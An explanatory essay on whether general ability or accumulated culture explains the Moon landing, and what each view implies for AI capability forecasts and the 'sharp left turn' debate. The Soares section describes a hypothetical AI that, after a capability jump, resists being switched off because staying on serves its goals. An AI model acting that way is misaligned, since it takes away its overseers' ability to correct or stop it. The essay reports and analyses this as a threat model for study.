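# Did general reasoning or accumulated knowledge take humans to the Moon, and what follows for AI?

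## Two explanations of the Moon landing

On 20 July 1969, Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin, astronauts of the American space agency NASA, landed on the Moon. Humans evolved in Africa and lived by hunting and gathering for most of their existence. Those foragers never had to calculate an orbit or keep liquid oxygen cold, so natural selection could not have favoured people for being good at either, yet their descendants did both with much the same brains.

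One common explanation, the general-ability reading, is that human brains can learn and solve problems in domains they were not shaped for, and that the Moon landing shows how far this ability reaches. The other, the accumulated-knowledge reading, is that the engineers of the 1960s succeeded because they had inherited skills, tools, theories and records from many generations, and that a human brain without that inheritance achieves rather little.

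Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) argue about this because humans are their main example of a mind that went far beyond the problems that shaped it. If general ability explains the landing, a program with a good enough learning method might solve problems quite unlike any in the material it learned from. If accumulated knowledge explains it, what a program can do depends mostly on that material, and machines may be slow to progress beyond it, as people were.

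### General ability

The best-known statement of the general-ability reading is *The Power of Intelligence*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI. Yudkowsky notes that the first humans had no claws, armour or venom, and could neither excrete steel nor find steel blades in nature. An observer who knew only the pace of biological evolution would have expected them to take another ten million years to fly across continents. They did it much sooner, and they also tamed fire, cultivated wheat and eradicated smallpox. These feats seem to have almost nothing in common, but they all came from the human brain, and Yudkowsky concludes that "one trick" produced them.

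Yudkowsky was answering people who doubted that an AI could do much in the world without money or a body. He replied that the first humans had no money either, and that humans had to invent guns. His reply is also relevant to the accumulated-knowledge explanation, because everything in the human inheritance was first devised by someone who had not inherited it.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, give a more careful version in *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, a web page that accompanies their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A falcon can dive at 240 miles per hour and a sperm whale can dive miles deep, but people in machines can go faster and deeper. They argue that humans cannot be born knowing how to build such machines, because our distant ancestors never worked with skyscrapers or Moon rockets and so could not have passed that knowledge on in their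 genes. The knowledge must come from an ability to learn about unfamiliar domains.

Yudkowsky and Soares treat generality as a matter of degree. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could only play chess. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat a leading Go player in 2016, used methods that its makers could adapt to chess and Atari video games. People can learn a far wider range of things, though still a limited one. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that there is no mature theory of generality. They can say that a more general mind predicts and steers in a wider range of environments, but they have no way of counting environments. As a rule of thumb, they look at how much a system learns and ignore how much it knows.

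The argument from genes is sound, but it shows only that nobody is born knowing how to build a rocket. The disagreement is about whether the engineers worked out how to build one themselves or learned it from teachers.

The page's own illustration has the same gap. Two people move to a new town. Alice memorises the routes she needs, such as left on Third Street, left at the second stoplight, and two more blocks to the hardware store. Beth studies a map. Alice may be quicker on her routes, but Beth can drive anywhere, can avoid rush-hour traffic, and would have a head start if someone asked her to design the streets of another town. Yudkowsky and Soares use Beth as an example of the deeper sort of learning, which seems right. But somebody else drew the map, and without it Beth would have had to explore street by street, so her advantage depends on the map as well as on her ability to use it.

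*Training data* are the examples or experience from which a system learns, such as the drives Alice memorised. *Generalisation* means performing well on cases that were not in the training data, as Beth does when she finds a street she has never visited. A case is *out-of-distribution* when it differs in kind from the training data and is not merely absent from it. A new address in the same town is absent from Beth's experience but of a familiar kind. Laying out another town is a different kind of task, and success at it would be much stronger evidence of general ability. People who disagree about Apollo often disagree about whether it was more like finding a new address or laying out another town.

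Most AI models learn in a separate phase before anyone uses them. The textbook *Deep Learning with Python* describes a model as a large curve that training fits to a dataset. The parameters stay frozen after training, and the book concludes that such a model is a static database that can only retrieve information. That conclusion goes further than the description supports, because a fitted curve also has values between and beyond the data points, and only experiments can show whether those values are any good.

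### Accumulated knowledge

The founding text for the accumulated-knowledge explanation is Joseph Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), which is about people and hardly discusses machines. Henrich, an evolutionary biologist at Harvard, starts from the observation that humans alone in the wild often fail to find food, build shelter or avoid predators, while human groups have spread into an enormous range of environments. Some of his cases are lost European explorers. He infers that the species owes its success to "collective brains", the ability of groups to stay connected and learn from one another over generations, rather than to innate intelligence. In a review of the book, the economist John Kay lists the Moon landing among the marvels that people usually attribute to big brains, and he reports Henrich's claim as being that we are not that smart.

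In this account, humans reached the Moon through *cumulative culture*, the build-up of knowledge over generations until it exceeds what one person could invent alone. Each generation learns much of what the last one knew, loses some of it, recombines the rest, adds a little and passes on the result. No one has to understand all of it.

In *What Makes Us Smart?*, Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) criticize what they call the "myth of the heroic brain", the assumption that rocket engines, bridges and vaccines come from the raw processing power of individual heads. They argue against the psychologist Steven Pinker, who wrote in 1997 that inventions happen when "some person knuckles down, racks his brain, musters his ingenuity". First, psychologists have spent decades cataloguing errors in human reasoning, which are hard to reconcile with the idea of the brain as a superb all-purpose problem solver.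 Second, different people keep coming up with the same things independently. Their examples include calculus, radio, the telephone, alternating current and natural selection. When the parts of an idea are already circulating in a community, more than one person can put them together.

When several people independently invent the same thing, that is good evidence that inventors need ideas already in circulation, but weaker evidence that their own abilities hardly mattered. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection, while many other naturalists had read the same books and did not.

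Henrich and Muthukrishna accept that the human brain is unusual. They estimate that it gained some 56 billion neurons over about two million years, and argue that selection favoured these for learning from others and teaching others, not for solving problems alone. They also include ways of thinking in our cultural inheritance, such as counting systems, fractions and standards of good evidence. Someone who has learned fractions can solve problems that an equally gifted person who hasn't cannot. So part of what looks like raw ability in a modern engineer was handed down by other people.

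### Two formulas

A comment on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers intend), reduces the dispute to two lines. The thread began with a game. Around the end of 2024 an AI safety researcher who writes as RohanS reported that o1, then a leading reasoning model from OpenAI, kept losing at tic-tac-toe to the same fork, game after game in a single conversation, even with encouragement to try something new. The user 1a3orn was only mildly surprised, and replied with a growing suspicion that "humans are general because of the data, not the algorithm". Another participant asked what that meant. The answer, evidently also 1a3orn's, gave two ways of thinking about general intelligence:

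- (general learning algorithm) + (data)
- (learning algorithm) + (general data)

The author called this a "fuzzy frame" and did "not fully endorse" it.

A learning algorithm here is any procedure that changes a brain or a program in response to experience. Both formulas combine a learning algorithm with data, but they differ in which of the two is "general". One has an algorithm powerful enough to learn from almost any data, while the other may have an ordinary algorithm that gets its breadth from learning what a whole civilisation knows.

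The comment names Yudkowsky's essay and Henrich's book as the seminal texts of the two views. Someone who believes in a general algorithm is impressed that a species that evolved in Africa could solve the problems of reaching another world. Someone who believes in general data points out that the United States had to hire Germans who had built rockets for the Nazis, and put them in charge, because experience with rockets mattered most. On this view, the people who walked on the Moon did not get their training data from the savannah, and the problem-solving unit may be civilisation rather than the brain.

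Neither formula is enough by itself to forecast how capable large language models, the text-trained systems behind today's chatbots, will become. According to the comment, someone who believes in the general algorithm may expect these models to fall short because they do badly outside their training domains. Someone who credits the data can reply that people do badly there too, and that science advances anyway because many people contribute to it over many lifetimes. *Limits to Learning*, a forum post that applies Henrich's ideas to AI, gives a gloomier version of the data formula, arguing that data set a fundamental limit to what we call intelligence. A forecast also depends a good deal on other questions, such as whether a system can produce useful new data of its own.

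The tic-tac-toe games prove little either way. Another forum user tried the same trick on o3-mini-high, a later OpenAI model, and it blocked the fork.

The answer depends partly on what "intelligence" means. In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed that it measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, with simpler environments given more weight. This suits the general-ability explanation, because a creature that reaches both the sea floor and the Moon scores well regardless of how it acquired the ability. In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet proposed instead measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its initial knowledge and its experience. This suits the accumulated-knowledge explanation better, because an engineer who builds a rocket using three centuries of physics scores lower than someone who builds one after starting with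 nothing. But humans might still be very efficient learners after accounting for that knowledge, so Chollet's measure doesn't prove Henrich right.

### Three different comparisons

"How did humans get to the Moon?" combines at least three questions, and an answer to one can be useless for answering the others.

**Why humans and not chimpanzees?** The brain must matter, since a chimpanzee that grew up in an engineering library would not build a rocket. Henrich's account also relies on a biological difference, which is that human brains evolved for learning from others. Collins (2016), in *Henrich’s The Secret of Our Success*, describes experiments in which a trained chimpanzee that sees ten digits flash up on a screen often recalls their order better than a person does, and chimpanzees reach the theoretically predicted play in matching pennies, a simple guessing game, faster than people do.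 If chimpanzees equal us in raw brainpower, the human advantage must lie elsewhere, perhaps in copying and teaching. Collins hints at doubts about the premise, and two narrow games are weak evidence for comparing the minds of two species. The two explanations are also closer on this question than they sound, because a brain that can learn rocketry from books has a general learning ability too. The remaining dispute is whether its main strength is finding solutions or learning other people's.

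Humans reached the Moon in 1969 and not in 50,000 BC, though both dates fall within the lifetime of our species. If brains were about equally good at both dates, they cannot explain the difference. The stock of knowledge had changed, along with population, wealth and institutions. This comparison favors the accumulated-knowledge explanation almost by construction, because it assumes brains stayed about the same. But a factor that stays constant can still be indispensable, as oxygen was to the rocket engineers even though the air also contained it in 50,000 BC. The accumulated-knowledge explanation also leaves open how people added to that knowledge in the first place.

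**Why do some people invent more than others?** 1a3orn describes the two attitudes somewhat unkindly. On the first, Newton and Einstein solved problems in several fields because they had exceptional general intelligence. On the second, they were somewhat cleverer than average and much more stubborn, took an opportunity that their peers might have taken, and ended up defending their bad ideas as fiercely as their good ones. Henrich and Muthukrishna add that the same person will appear more creative in a larger population or network. None of this applies to the chimpanzee question, because everyone in the comparison has a human brain. Even if differences in talent between inventors didn't matter, the human brain could still be what separates inventors from apes.

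AI research has rough counterparts to all three. A developer can change the learning method, keep the method and add training data, or ask why one of two similar systems finds a solution that the other misses. A gain from more data does not rule out that a better method would also have helped.

### Ability times knowledge

If the effects of ability and knowledge multiply, the Moon landing cannot be divided into a share due to each.

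Suppose that achievement equals ability times knowledge. An early group has ability 2 and knowledge 2, and so achieves 4. A later group has ability 4 and knowledge 10, and achieves 40. The gain is 36. The credit that ability gets for it depends on which factor changes first in the calculation:

| Order of the changes | Steps | Gain from ability | Gain from knowledge | Ability's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
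| Ability, then knowledge | 4 → 8 → 40 | 4 | 32 | 11% |
| Knowledge, then ability | 4 → 20 → 40 | 20 | 16 | 56% |

The groups are the same in both rows, but doubling ability adds only 4 when there is little knowledge to apply it to, and 20 when there is plenty. If the factors were added instead of multiplied, achievement would rise from 4 to 14, with 2 of the gain from ability and 8 from knowledge in either order, so it would make sense to give each a share of the credit. Because they are multiplied, setting either factor to zero reduces achievement from 40 to zero, so either could be credited with all of it.

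Using ratios avoids the problem of order. If ability doubled and knowledge grew fivefold, for example, together they made a tenfold difference. But the ratios depend on which two groups are compared. The ratio for ability may be close to 1 between a forager of 50,000 BC and an Apollo engineer, but it is nowhere near 1 between a chimpanzee and the same engineer. Two people can therefore give opposite answers and both be right if one is thinking of the forager and the other of the chimpanzee.

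Multiplying ability by knowledge is a simplification because the two may not be independent. If learning fractions makes people better at solving problems, then knowledge raises ability. If culture drove the growth of the brain, then knowledge also raised ability over evolutionary time. Holding one factor constant therefore takes some care.

The two factors can be separated, at least roughly, by looking at how the result changes when one varies and the other stays fixed. Henrich and Muthukrishna describe an attempt by Winkler and colleagues, who combined American patents with census data from 1880 to 1940. People with the same surname, who presumably shared some background, took out more patents when they lived in counties with more diverse populations. Surname is a crude control, since the more inventive members of a family may have moved to those counties, so the researchers also used chance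 influences on where immigrants settled, such as which towns happened to have a railway nearby.

Comparisons can be much more tightly controlled with AI. A developer can train one program on two different bodies of text, or two programs on the same text, and compare what they can do. If a program solves a new kind of problem only after very similar problems are added to its training data, the result suggests that the data made the difference, whereas achieving the same with a better learning method and unchanged data suggests that the algorithm did.

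## Was the Moon outside what humans were trained on?

Writers who use the Moon landing as evidence about AI usually rely on a much looser comparison than two programs that learned from the same text. They compare the training of an AI with the evolution of humans. The argument has four steps:

1. Natural selection shaped human brains on the problems of foragers, such as finding food, raising children and getting on with other people.
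2. People with those brains built rockets and flew to the Moon.
3. So abilities can spread far beyond the problems that selected for them.
4. So the abilities of an AI may spread far beyond the problems in its training data.

In *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in disaster, Yudkowsky wrote that hominids, "once they finally started to generalize, generalized their capabilities to Moon landings" (quoted in Steven Byrnes's 2025 *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*). He argued that abilities can be expected to spread this way because a mind with false beliefs makes false predictions, and events correct it, whether the subject is antelopes or orbits. The skills of finding out what the world is like and which actions will change it are therefore much the same in every subject. A process that merely keeps whatever works better will tend to produce those skills, even if it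 works on a narrow set of problems.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) used human evolution to argue that better minds are not prohibitively hard to make. Natural selection did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from the earlier *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so the difficulty can't have been rising very steeply. A footnote calls this argument "incredibly oversimplified". Farming, science and computers never let people enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, but an AI could use its gains to improve itself, so its progress might be steeper than ours.

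Nearly everyone accepts that humans reached the Moon with brains that evolved when they were foragers, but people disagree about what in human history corresponds to the training of an AI.

### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares expects that some team will eventually have an AI that generalises well enough to master physics, bioengineering and psychology, and that it could then threaten the whole world more or less on its own. The AI would probably not need explicit training for its most skilled feats, just as humans reached the Moon without spending many generations "killing off the least-successful rocket engineers". Soares expects its alignment to prove shallow at the same time. The *sharp left turn* is the conjecture that an AI's abilities will at some point spread quickly across many domains while its alignment does not keep up.

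Soares relies mainly on the human example to support the claim about speed. If you plotted the greatest airspeed, altitude and carrying capacity reached by any animal over time, the curves would bend sharply upward once humans had machines.

Soares argues that alignment fails because of what training teaches. Many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, so quite different systems should end up with similar abilities, but nothing comparable pulls their goals towards what the developers want. Soares imagines a company that successfully trains an AI in video games and simulated worlds to follow instructions, accept removal from a game and leave the landscape alone. After the turn, the AI still judges situations accurately, but it starts to resist being switched off, because a system with almost any goal can achieve more of it by staying on.

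Contraception is the human precedent. Selection favoured people who enjoyed food and sex, because eating and having sex led to descendants. When people became clever enough to understand this connection, they invented condoms rather than starting to care about how many descendants they had.

Soares also means AIs that don't rewrite themselves, since humans outstripped the other animals with very little control over their own brains. Soares admits to summarising a position instead of arguing for it. One possible reply is that the human advantage was simply the invention of culture, and that nothing inside an existing culture could pull ahead in the same way. Soares mentions this reply but does not answer it.

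### A fresh brain and different data

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, developed that reply the following year in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). He argues that people who reason from evolution to AI compare the wrong processes. Selection shapes genes, the genes build a brain with certain drives and a certain way of learning, and the brain then learns from birth to death. This *lifetime learning* is the part that resembles AI training. If selection resembles anything in AI development, it is the developers' search through different network designs and settings.

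An Apollo engineer born in 1930 had learned English, long division, Newton's laws and how fuel pumps fail, but had never learned to track antelope. Evolution had produced a learning system, and some copies of it grew up among foragers. Much later, "a fresh version of the same system" grew up among textbooks. Pope regards these as separate training runs on different data, so it is unsurprising that they produced people who behave differently. Testing how a trained forager generalises would mean asking an adult hunter to do orbital calculations without any teaching.

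This is a good objection to the argument as people usually state it. A model whose parameters stay frozen after training is like the adult hunter, and we can infer very little from the Moon landing about how that hunter would have done. But part of the argument still holds. Natural selection tuned human learning on foraging, and it also worked on rocketry, so a learning method can work well in domains it wasn't tuned for. In AI, for example, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, came out of work on translation and later did well with images and games. In all these cases, though, the learner got new data for the new domain. Even the engineer's data did not include a working Moon rocket, so somebody still had to get from the textbooks to the Saturn V, and we can't learn from evolution how large that step was.

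Pope also explains why human progress sped up enormously. Most animals are in roughly the situation of a model whose developer trains it for months, makes a tiny change to its design based on how well it did, deletes it and starts again. What an animal learns dies with it, and only a slightly altered mix of genes survives. Humans used culture to pass on part of what each generation learned, so progress could speed up without any leap in the quality of individual brains.

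Pope argues that AI developers have no comparable waste to recover because they already use most of their computing power on one long training run and little on searching through designs. OpenAI, for instance, predicted some of GPT-4's performance from smaller models that had used 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power. Developers start each new model from scratch, but it uses so much more computing power than the last one that keeping the old computation would not help much. To reproduce the human jump, a developer would have to build a learner whose own objective leaves out what the developer wants, give it billions of times more optimisation than went into its design, and leave it unsupervised. Pope compares evolution to a carmaker whose cars sometimes explode because its managers, "insane space clowns", use landmines as hubcaps, so other carmakers have nothing to learn from its accident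 record.

In the comments on Pope's essay, someone later asked whether newer models that reason at length before answering come close to meeting those conditions. Another commenter thought they did not, because developers can adjust a model based on the contents of its reasoning, whereas natural selection cannot draw on what an animal learned. The commenter added that the model does not start from nothing after each problem.

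### How much faster is culture?

Pope estimates the size of the waste by assuming that a brain updates itself twice a second, which Pope considers conservative, and that a generation lasts 20 years, or about 630 million seconds. One person's brain then makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time that selection takes to make one. If only one part in 10,000 of what a generation learns gets into the lasting culture, that leaves about 120,000 updates, which Pope rounds to 100,000. Culture would then advance 100,000 times faster than genes.

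The two updates a second hardly matter, since with a tenth as many culture would still be 12,000 times faster. Far more depends on the assumption that one update of a brain is worth as much as one generation of selection. Pope thinks the brain's updates are probably worth more, because brains learn by a better method. But half a second of one life is an odd thing to set against the births and deaths of a whole generation. Most half-seconds teach a person nothing new, and people who live together learn many of the same things. A round of selection, on the other hand, reflects how everyone in the population fared with their slightly different genes. Nobody knows the exchange rate, and the answer changes in direct proportion to it:

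| Share of learning passed on | Worth of one brain update, in generations of selection | Speed of culture relative to genes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 120,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1/1,000 | 120 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1/1,000,000 | 0.12 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,200 |

If a brain update is worth only a millionth of a generation of selection, culture is slower than genes. That figure may be too pessimistic, but the estimate doesn't rule it out.

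History provides another check on the estimate that culture moves 100,000 times faster than genes. At that rate, one 20-year generation of culture equals two million years of genetic change. Yet *Homo sapiens* appeared around 300,000 years ago and, according to a timeline in the comment thread, at first had technology much like that of other hominids. Farming began about 12,000 years ago and writing about 6,000, so people hunted and gathered for more than 14,000 generations. Either most of what they learned counted for very little by this measure, or they passed on much less than one part in 10,000. The estimate therefore better describes how fast culture could move once people had learned to keep what they knew. It doesn't explain when or why they learned to do so.

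Pope's main point doesn't depend on the exact number. Brains, unlike genes, learn within a lifetime, and a species that saves some of what its members learn has a resource that other species lose.

### Why only humans?

In the last row of the table, an animal that passes on only a millionth of what it learns still has a culture 1,200 times faster than its genes. Young animals of many species learn from their parents. Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, objected in the comment thread that if Pope's explanation were right, each of these species should have built a civilisation. None did, so Kulveit concluded the explanation fails.

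Pope replied that the other channels between generations are saturated, meaning that the advantage animals get from their parents does not grow from one generation to the next, and that only humans could keep passing on more.

In a simple model of saturation, each generation adds one unit of new knowledge and passes on a constant share of everything it knows. If the share is 50%, the stock of knowledge levels off at two units, because each generation then loses as much as it adds. The ceiling is ten units if the share is 90%, and 100 units if it is 99%. If nothing is lost, the stock grows forever. A species can therefore teach its young for a million years and still stay at a low ceiling, which answers the objection that every species with some teaching should have accumulated knowledge as humans did.

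But the same model supports Kulveit's argument in another way. A seemingly modest improvement in teaching, from 90% to 99%, multiplies the ceiling by ten, so a smooth change in an ability can produce an abrupt change in what a species achieves. Yudkowsky used nuclear fission to make a related point. In the first man-made chain reaction, each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. If the average had been slightly below one, it would have levelled off.

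Jacob Cannell, another LessWrong writer, answered Kulveit that symbolic language pushed humans over the threshold. Other animals can pass on a hunting technique or a change to their surroundings, but without symbols none of them can pass on much general knowledge about the world. In Cannell's account, civilisation began when people passed on more new knowledge than death destroyed. This fits the model well, but Kulveit thought it supported the objection, because language is more like new software than like more data. A modem can suddenly get far more out of an old telephone wire that already had the capacity.

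Kulveit listed several other candidate explanations. Ideas that spread from brain to brain may have begun to evolve in their own right. People may have needed bigger brains to outwit one another, or to live in larger groups. They may also have domesticated themselves by favouring the less aggressive, which would have made large-scale cooperation possible. More than one of these could be true. Kulveit concluded that evolution teaches us little about AI "because we don't know why what happened happened", and added that this does not make evolution strong evidence for a sharp left turn either.

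One defender of Pope cited Henrich's book, which reports that four-year-olds do no better than chimpanzees of the same age on many mental tests, but far better when they can solve the problem by imitation. Kulveit replied that culture had shaped human biology for a long time before today's children were born, so testing them can't show what started that process.

Something other than teaching could also have changed. Another participant in the comment thread imagined a species in which parents pass on everything they know. Meerkats with all the knowledge of their ancestors would probably still live like meerkats, and be perhaps 30% better at it. They would then be limited by what they can do with knowledge, or by how much new knowledge they can produce. So general learning ability is again part of the explanation, and it need not have risen smoothly over human evolution. A reader of Pope's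 essay added that humans seem to have taken off at least twice, once when they pulled ahead of other hominids and again after the invention of farming. The start of cumulative culture can explain only one of these by itself, though brains may also have kept changing in between.

Kulveit is right that the human takeoff still needs explaining, and Pope was wrong to write that there was nothing else to explain. But however humans came to have textbooks, the comparison between the hunter and the engineer still holds, because only the engineer had read them.

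### Is the human takeoff evidence at all?

Pope concluded that AI forecasters should stop referring to evolution, even as an illustration. Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, called this "quite a leap", since few historical comparisons would meet such a standard.

Pope's reply to Mowshowitz puts the disagreement in terms of probabilities. As Pope reads Soares, a human takeoff was almost certain if learning systems have a general tendency to take off, and almost impossible otherwise. Seeing one would then be very strong evidence for the tendency. Pope thinks that it was almost certain either way, because culture released about a billion times more learning than selection had been using. (This is the 1.2 billion from the estimate, before the allowance for what gets lost.)

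Suppose, for illustration, that someone starts with odds of 1 to 4 that the general tendency exists. If a human takeoff is ten times as likely with the tendency as without it, the odds rise to 10 to 4. If it is equally likely in both cases, the odds stay at 1 to 4, and the Moon landing is not evidence for or against the tendency.

Mowshowitz asks us to imagine that civilisation had instead developed gradually over millions of years, among people who cared above all about their number of descendants. He argues that this history would have been reassuring, so what actually happened must be at least a little worrying. That follows, but if the reassuring history was never likely, its absence should worry us very little, and Pope thinks it was practically impossible.

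Kulveit's objection, which matters more here, is that many species lost nearly everything their members learned in a lifetime, but only one took off. That loss alone therefore did not make a takeoff almost certain, and something else was necessary. Pope later accepted this and argued that the loss could be one of several necessary conditions, in which case an AI that doesn't lose its learning this way would still not repeat the human jump.

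The remaining question is whether AI really lacks the ability to accumulate knowledge. Kulveit pointed out that if you explain something new to GPT-4 and then open a new chat, it has forgotten, which resembles how an animal's learning is lost when it dies. A commenter replied that models learn so much more in training than in conversation that keeping everything from conversations would add little. That answer was stronger in 2023 than it is now, because models now spend long periods working on a single problem.

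### Sudden or gradual, broad or narrow

People who worry about the sharp left turn expect gains that are both sudden and broad, but an AI could have either without the other. It might become very good at biology within a month and stay mediocre at law, or improve slowly at everything. The danger is greatest if both happen together, because developers will have tested their alignment methods only on weaker systems in fewer domains.

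On Soares's account, good test results before the turn are not very reassuring. An AI that gives the right answers to moral questions has shown that it knows the answers, which is an ability like any other. Developers would need a method they had good reason to trust in advance, since they might not get to try again.

Pope thinks sudden gains are possible. AI could speed up AI research, or an AI could collect its own data, for example by running biological experiments very quickly. But these would give a smaller jump than culture gave humans, and developers can already study weak versions of both. Pope also expects the gains to be narrower. Humans became good at so many things because science extended their training data into one domain after another, so an AI should need new data from each new domain too. A developer who knows what data a system has learned from would have some idea of where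 to look for new abilities.

Byrnes mostly agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor guide to AI, but disagrees about the need for new data. Some scientists learn far more than others from each measurement, and a great deal of published data has not been analysed properly. An AI that could generate ideas, select the good ones and keep building on them might therefore make a lot of progress without collecting new data. Byrnes replaces evolution with an imagined designer, Ev, who built humans 100,000 years ago, gave them sensible drives such as a taste for sweet food, and came back today to find ice cream and weight-loss drugs. The drives had not changed, but humans had invented options that Ev never considered. This version avoids Pope's objection, because Ev stands for the programmers and a human lifetime stands for training. It also shows how alignment could fail without a single dramatic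 jump. Byrnes would bet on a transition "more gradual than literally a single run" of training, though it might last only a couple of years.

So far the gains from larger models have been fairly smooth, which some people find comforting. In an exchange under Byrnes's review, one participant expected abilities to keep scaling predictably, so that developers could learn from each generation of models before building the next. Another replied that this was inferring "never" from "not yet", but called their own reply uncharitable. It does seem a little uncharitable, since a smooth record is some evidence that future gains will be smooth too. But chimpanzees also had a smooth record, and so did our own ancestors until quite recently.

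Pope's reasons for optimism about alignment itself are weaker. Pope lists eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in AI, such as better training schedules and more efficient networks, and expects no disastrous conflict between any pair of them. This is an untested prediction about 88 combinations, though Pope urges people to test them. A commenter pointed out that these are advances in how developers build a model, whereas Soares and Yudkowsky worry about what a model becomes able to do. An alignment method that keeps working on a new network design may still fail on a system that can think about how to avoid being switched off. Pope replied that the list was only about what happens if AI takes over AI research, which is fair, but doesn't address Soares and Yudkowsky's worry.

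### Three predictions

The accounts disagree about what developers would find if they changed a model's training data.

If humans reached the Moon mainly through general learning ability, a capable model that had read nothing written after 1900 should be able to work out some of the physics of the next few decades. If they relied mainly on accumulated knowledge, the model should get about as far as people had got in 1900 and then stall, or advance about as slowly as they did. The useful test cases are ideas that the evidence already supported but nearly everyone missed. Ideas that several people of the time found independently don't separate the two accounts, because a good model should find them under either one. Ideas that depended on a measurement nobody had yet made don't separate them either, because neither account implies that a model should be able to guess the result.

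Pope's account also implies that a model should be strong where its training data are plentiful and varied and weak where they are thin, and that it should improve in a domain mostly after its developers add data from that domain. Soares would expect gains in one domain to carry over to others, so a model that got much better at mathematics and programming would also improve at engineering problems unlike any it had seen. Both expect some transfer between similar subjects, but they disagree about how quickly it declines as the subjects become less alike, and whether it declines more slowly in more capable models.

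Skill can grow without new human data. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, became superhuman at chess by playing against itself. This contradicts a strict version of the accumulated-knowledge explanation, but Pope never held that version. In the reply to Mowshowitz, Pope argues that a system can keep improving on its own output as long as something can distinguish good output from bad. The rules of chess do this perfectly, and a proof-checking program does it for mathematics, but scientific theories and military strategies have no such check, so Pope expects improvement to run out there. Byrnes replies that people built up mathematics for centuries without proof-checking programs, by judging for themselves which ideas made sense, and expects that a future AI will be able to do the same in any domain. More success at chess and formal proof would therefore not settle their disagreement, but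 an AI that kept getting better at something like economics or philosophy, with no new human data and no outside check, would be strong evidence against Pope's view.

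## Can thinking add knowledge that no textbook contains?

The Apollo engineers could learn Newton's laws at school, but Newton had to work them out without a textbook that contained them. *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (Byrnes, March 2026) makes the same point in AI terms, noting that billions of people over thousands of years invented language, mathematics, science and a world economy "without angels dropping new training data from the heavens".

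Believers in accumulated knowledge accept this, but they disagree about how the new knowledge arose, especially how much of it came from someone sitting down and thinking.

### Small steps

The snow houses of the central Inuit stayed above 10°C inside when it was below −25°C outside, while the walls stayed close enough to freezing that they didn't melt. *The Earthling's Secret Weapon* (Levy, 2016), a philosophy paper about whether AI will outstrip us, argues that no single person could have thought up everything needed to live in such a place. Each generation made small changes, some by accident, and kept the ones that worked. Choosing which to keep may take little intelligence, since almost anyone can see that one bow is better than another. People can also keep a custom without knowing why it works, as they do with many food taboos.

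Small steps can achieve a lot when each one gives a sign of progress. A lock with ten dials, each numbered from 0 to 9, has ten billion combinations. Someone who gets no sign of progress may have to try them all, which would take 27 million years at one a day. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right number, a hundred tries are enough, even for someone who knows nothing about locks.

Arctic clothing can be improved one step at a time, because an extra layer of stocking makes the feet warmer at once. Scientific theories often can't, since half of a theory may explain nothing. *Limits to Learning* treats Einstein's work much like the clothing. It says that Galileo's principle of relativity, Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism, Riemann's geometry of curved spaces and some puzzling measurements of the speed of light were all in circulation, and that Einstein's was just the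 first brain in which they recombined. But even twenty ideas can be combined in about a million ways, almost all of them useless. Einstein spent some eight years on general relativity and rejected a good deal on paper, without waiting for an experiment. The essay explains where his ideas came from, but not how he picked the right combination.

Its better evidence is about simple ideas that people missed. Roman numerals dominated in western Europe for over a thousand years, although they are clumsy for arithmetic and have no zero. A child can learn the Hindu-Arabic system, but generations of intelligent Europeans failed to invent it, and Europe finally got it from translations of Arabic books. People who learn something easily tend to think they could have invented it themselves.

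### Mathematicians in a locked building

In his essay on the sharp left turn, Byrnes says progress requires generating ideas, selecting the better ones, and building on those that survive. Natural selection does all three through mutation, survival and inheritance, and science does them too. Byrnes complains that Pope's account of culture covers only the first, the production and spread of ideas. An AI with only that ingredient could keep up with human knowledge and add a little to it, as long as people sorted its output. Without that sorting, its good ideas would be lost among the nonsense it also produced.

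To show what all three can do together, Byrnes imagines locking a group of mathematicians in a building for a month with pens and paper. They will come out knowing more mathematics than when they went in, although they received no new data. AlphaZero can use the rules of chess to determine who has won, but the mathematicians rely on what Byrnes calls *discernment*, a person's sense of whether an idea is plausible and fits with everything else.

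A very old theorem is a good example of knowledge that thought alone can reach. A prime is a whole number greater than 1 that only 1 and itself divide exactly. Do the primes ever run out? Someone who multiplies the first few together and adds 1 will notice a pattern:

- 2 × 3 + 1 = 7
- 2 × 3 × 5 + 1 = 31
- 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 + 1 = 211
- 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 + 1 = 2,311

All four results are prime, but this recipe doesn't always produce a prime. The next case is 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 + 1 = 30,031, which is 59 × 509. Both factors are primes missing from the list. They had to be, because dividing 30,031 by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1. The same argument works for any finite list of primes, so there are infinitely many primes.

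The mathematician came up with an idea, rejected it, and used what was left to write a proof that others could build on. This required no measurement, but it did require multiplication and division, which most people learn from someone else.

### Judging one's own work

Selection can work by experiment or by discernment, and most human progress mixes the two. Evolution uses only experiment, since no understanding guides it, and the search for primes used only discernment.

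According to Pope, a learner must be better at judging its outputs than at producing them to learn without outside help. It can then produce many outputs, score them, and train on the best. Suppose a program gives sound answers 10% of the time, and accepts 90% of its sound answers and 10% of its bad ones. Of every 100 answers, it will keep nine sound ones and nine bad ones. If it learns to produce answers in that proportion, half of its next batch will be sound.

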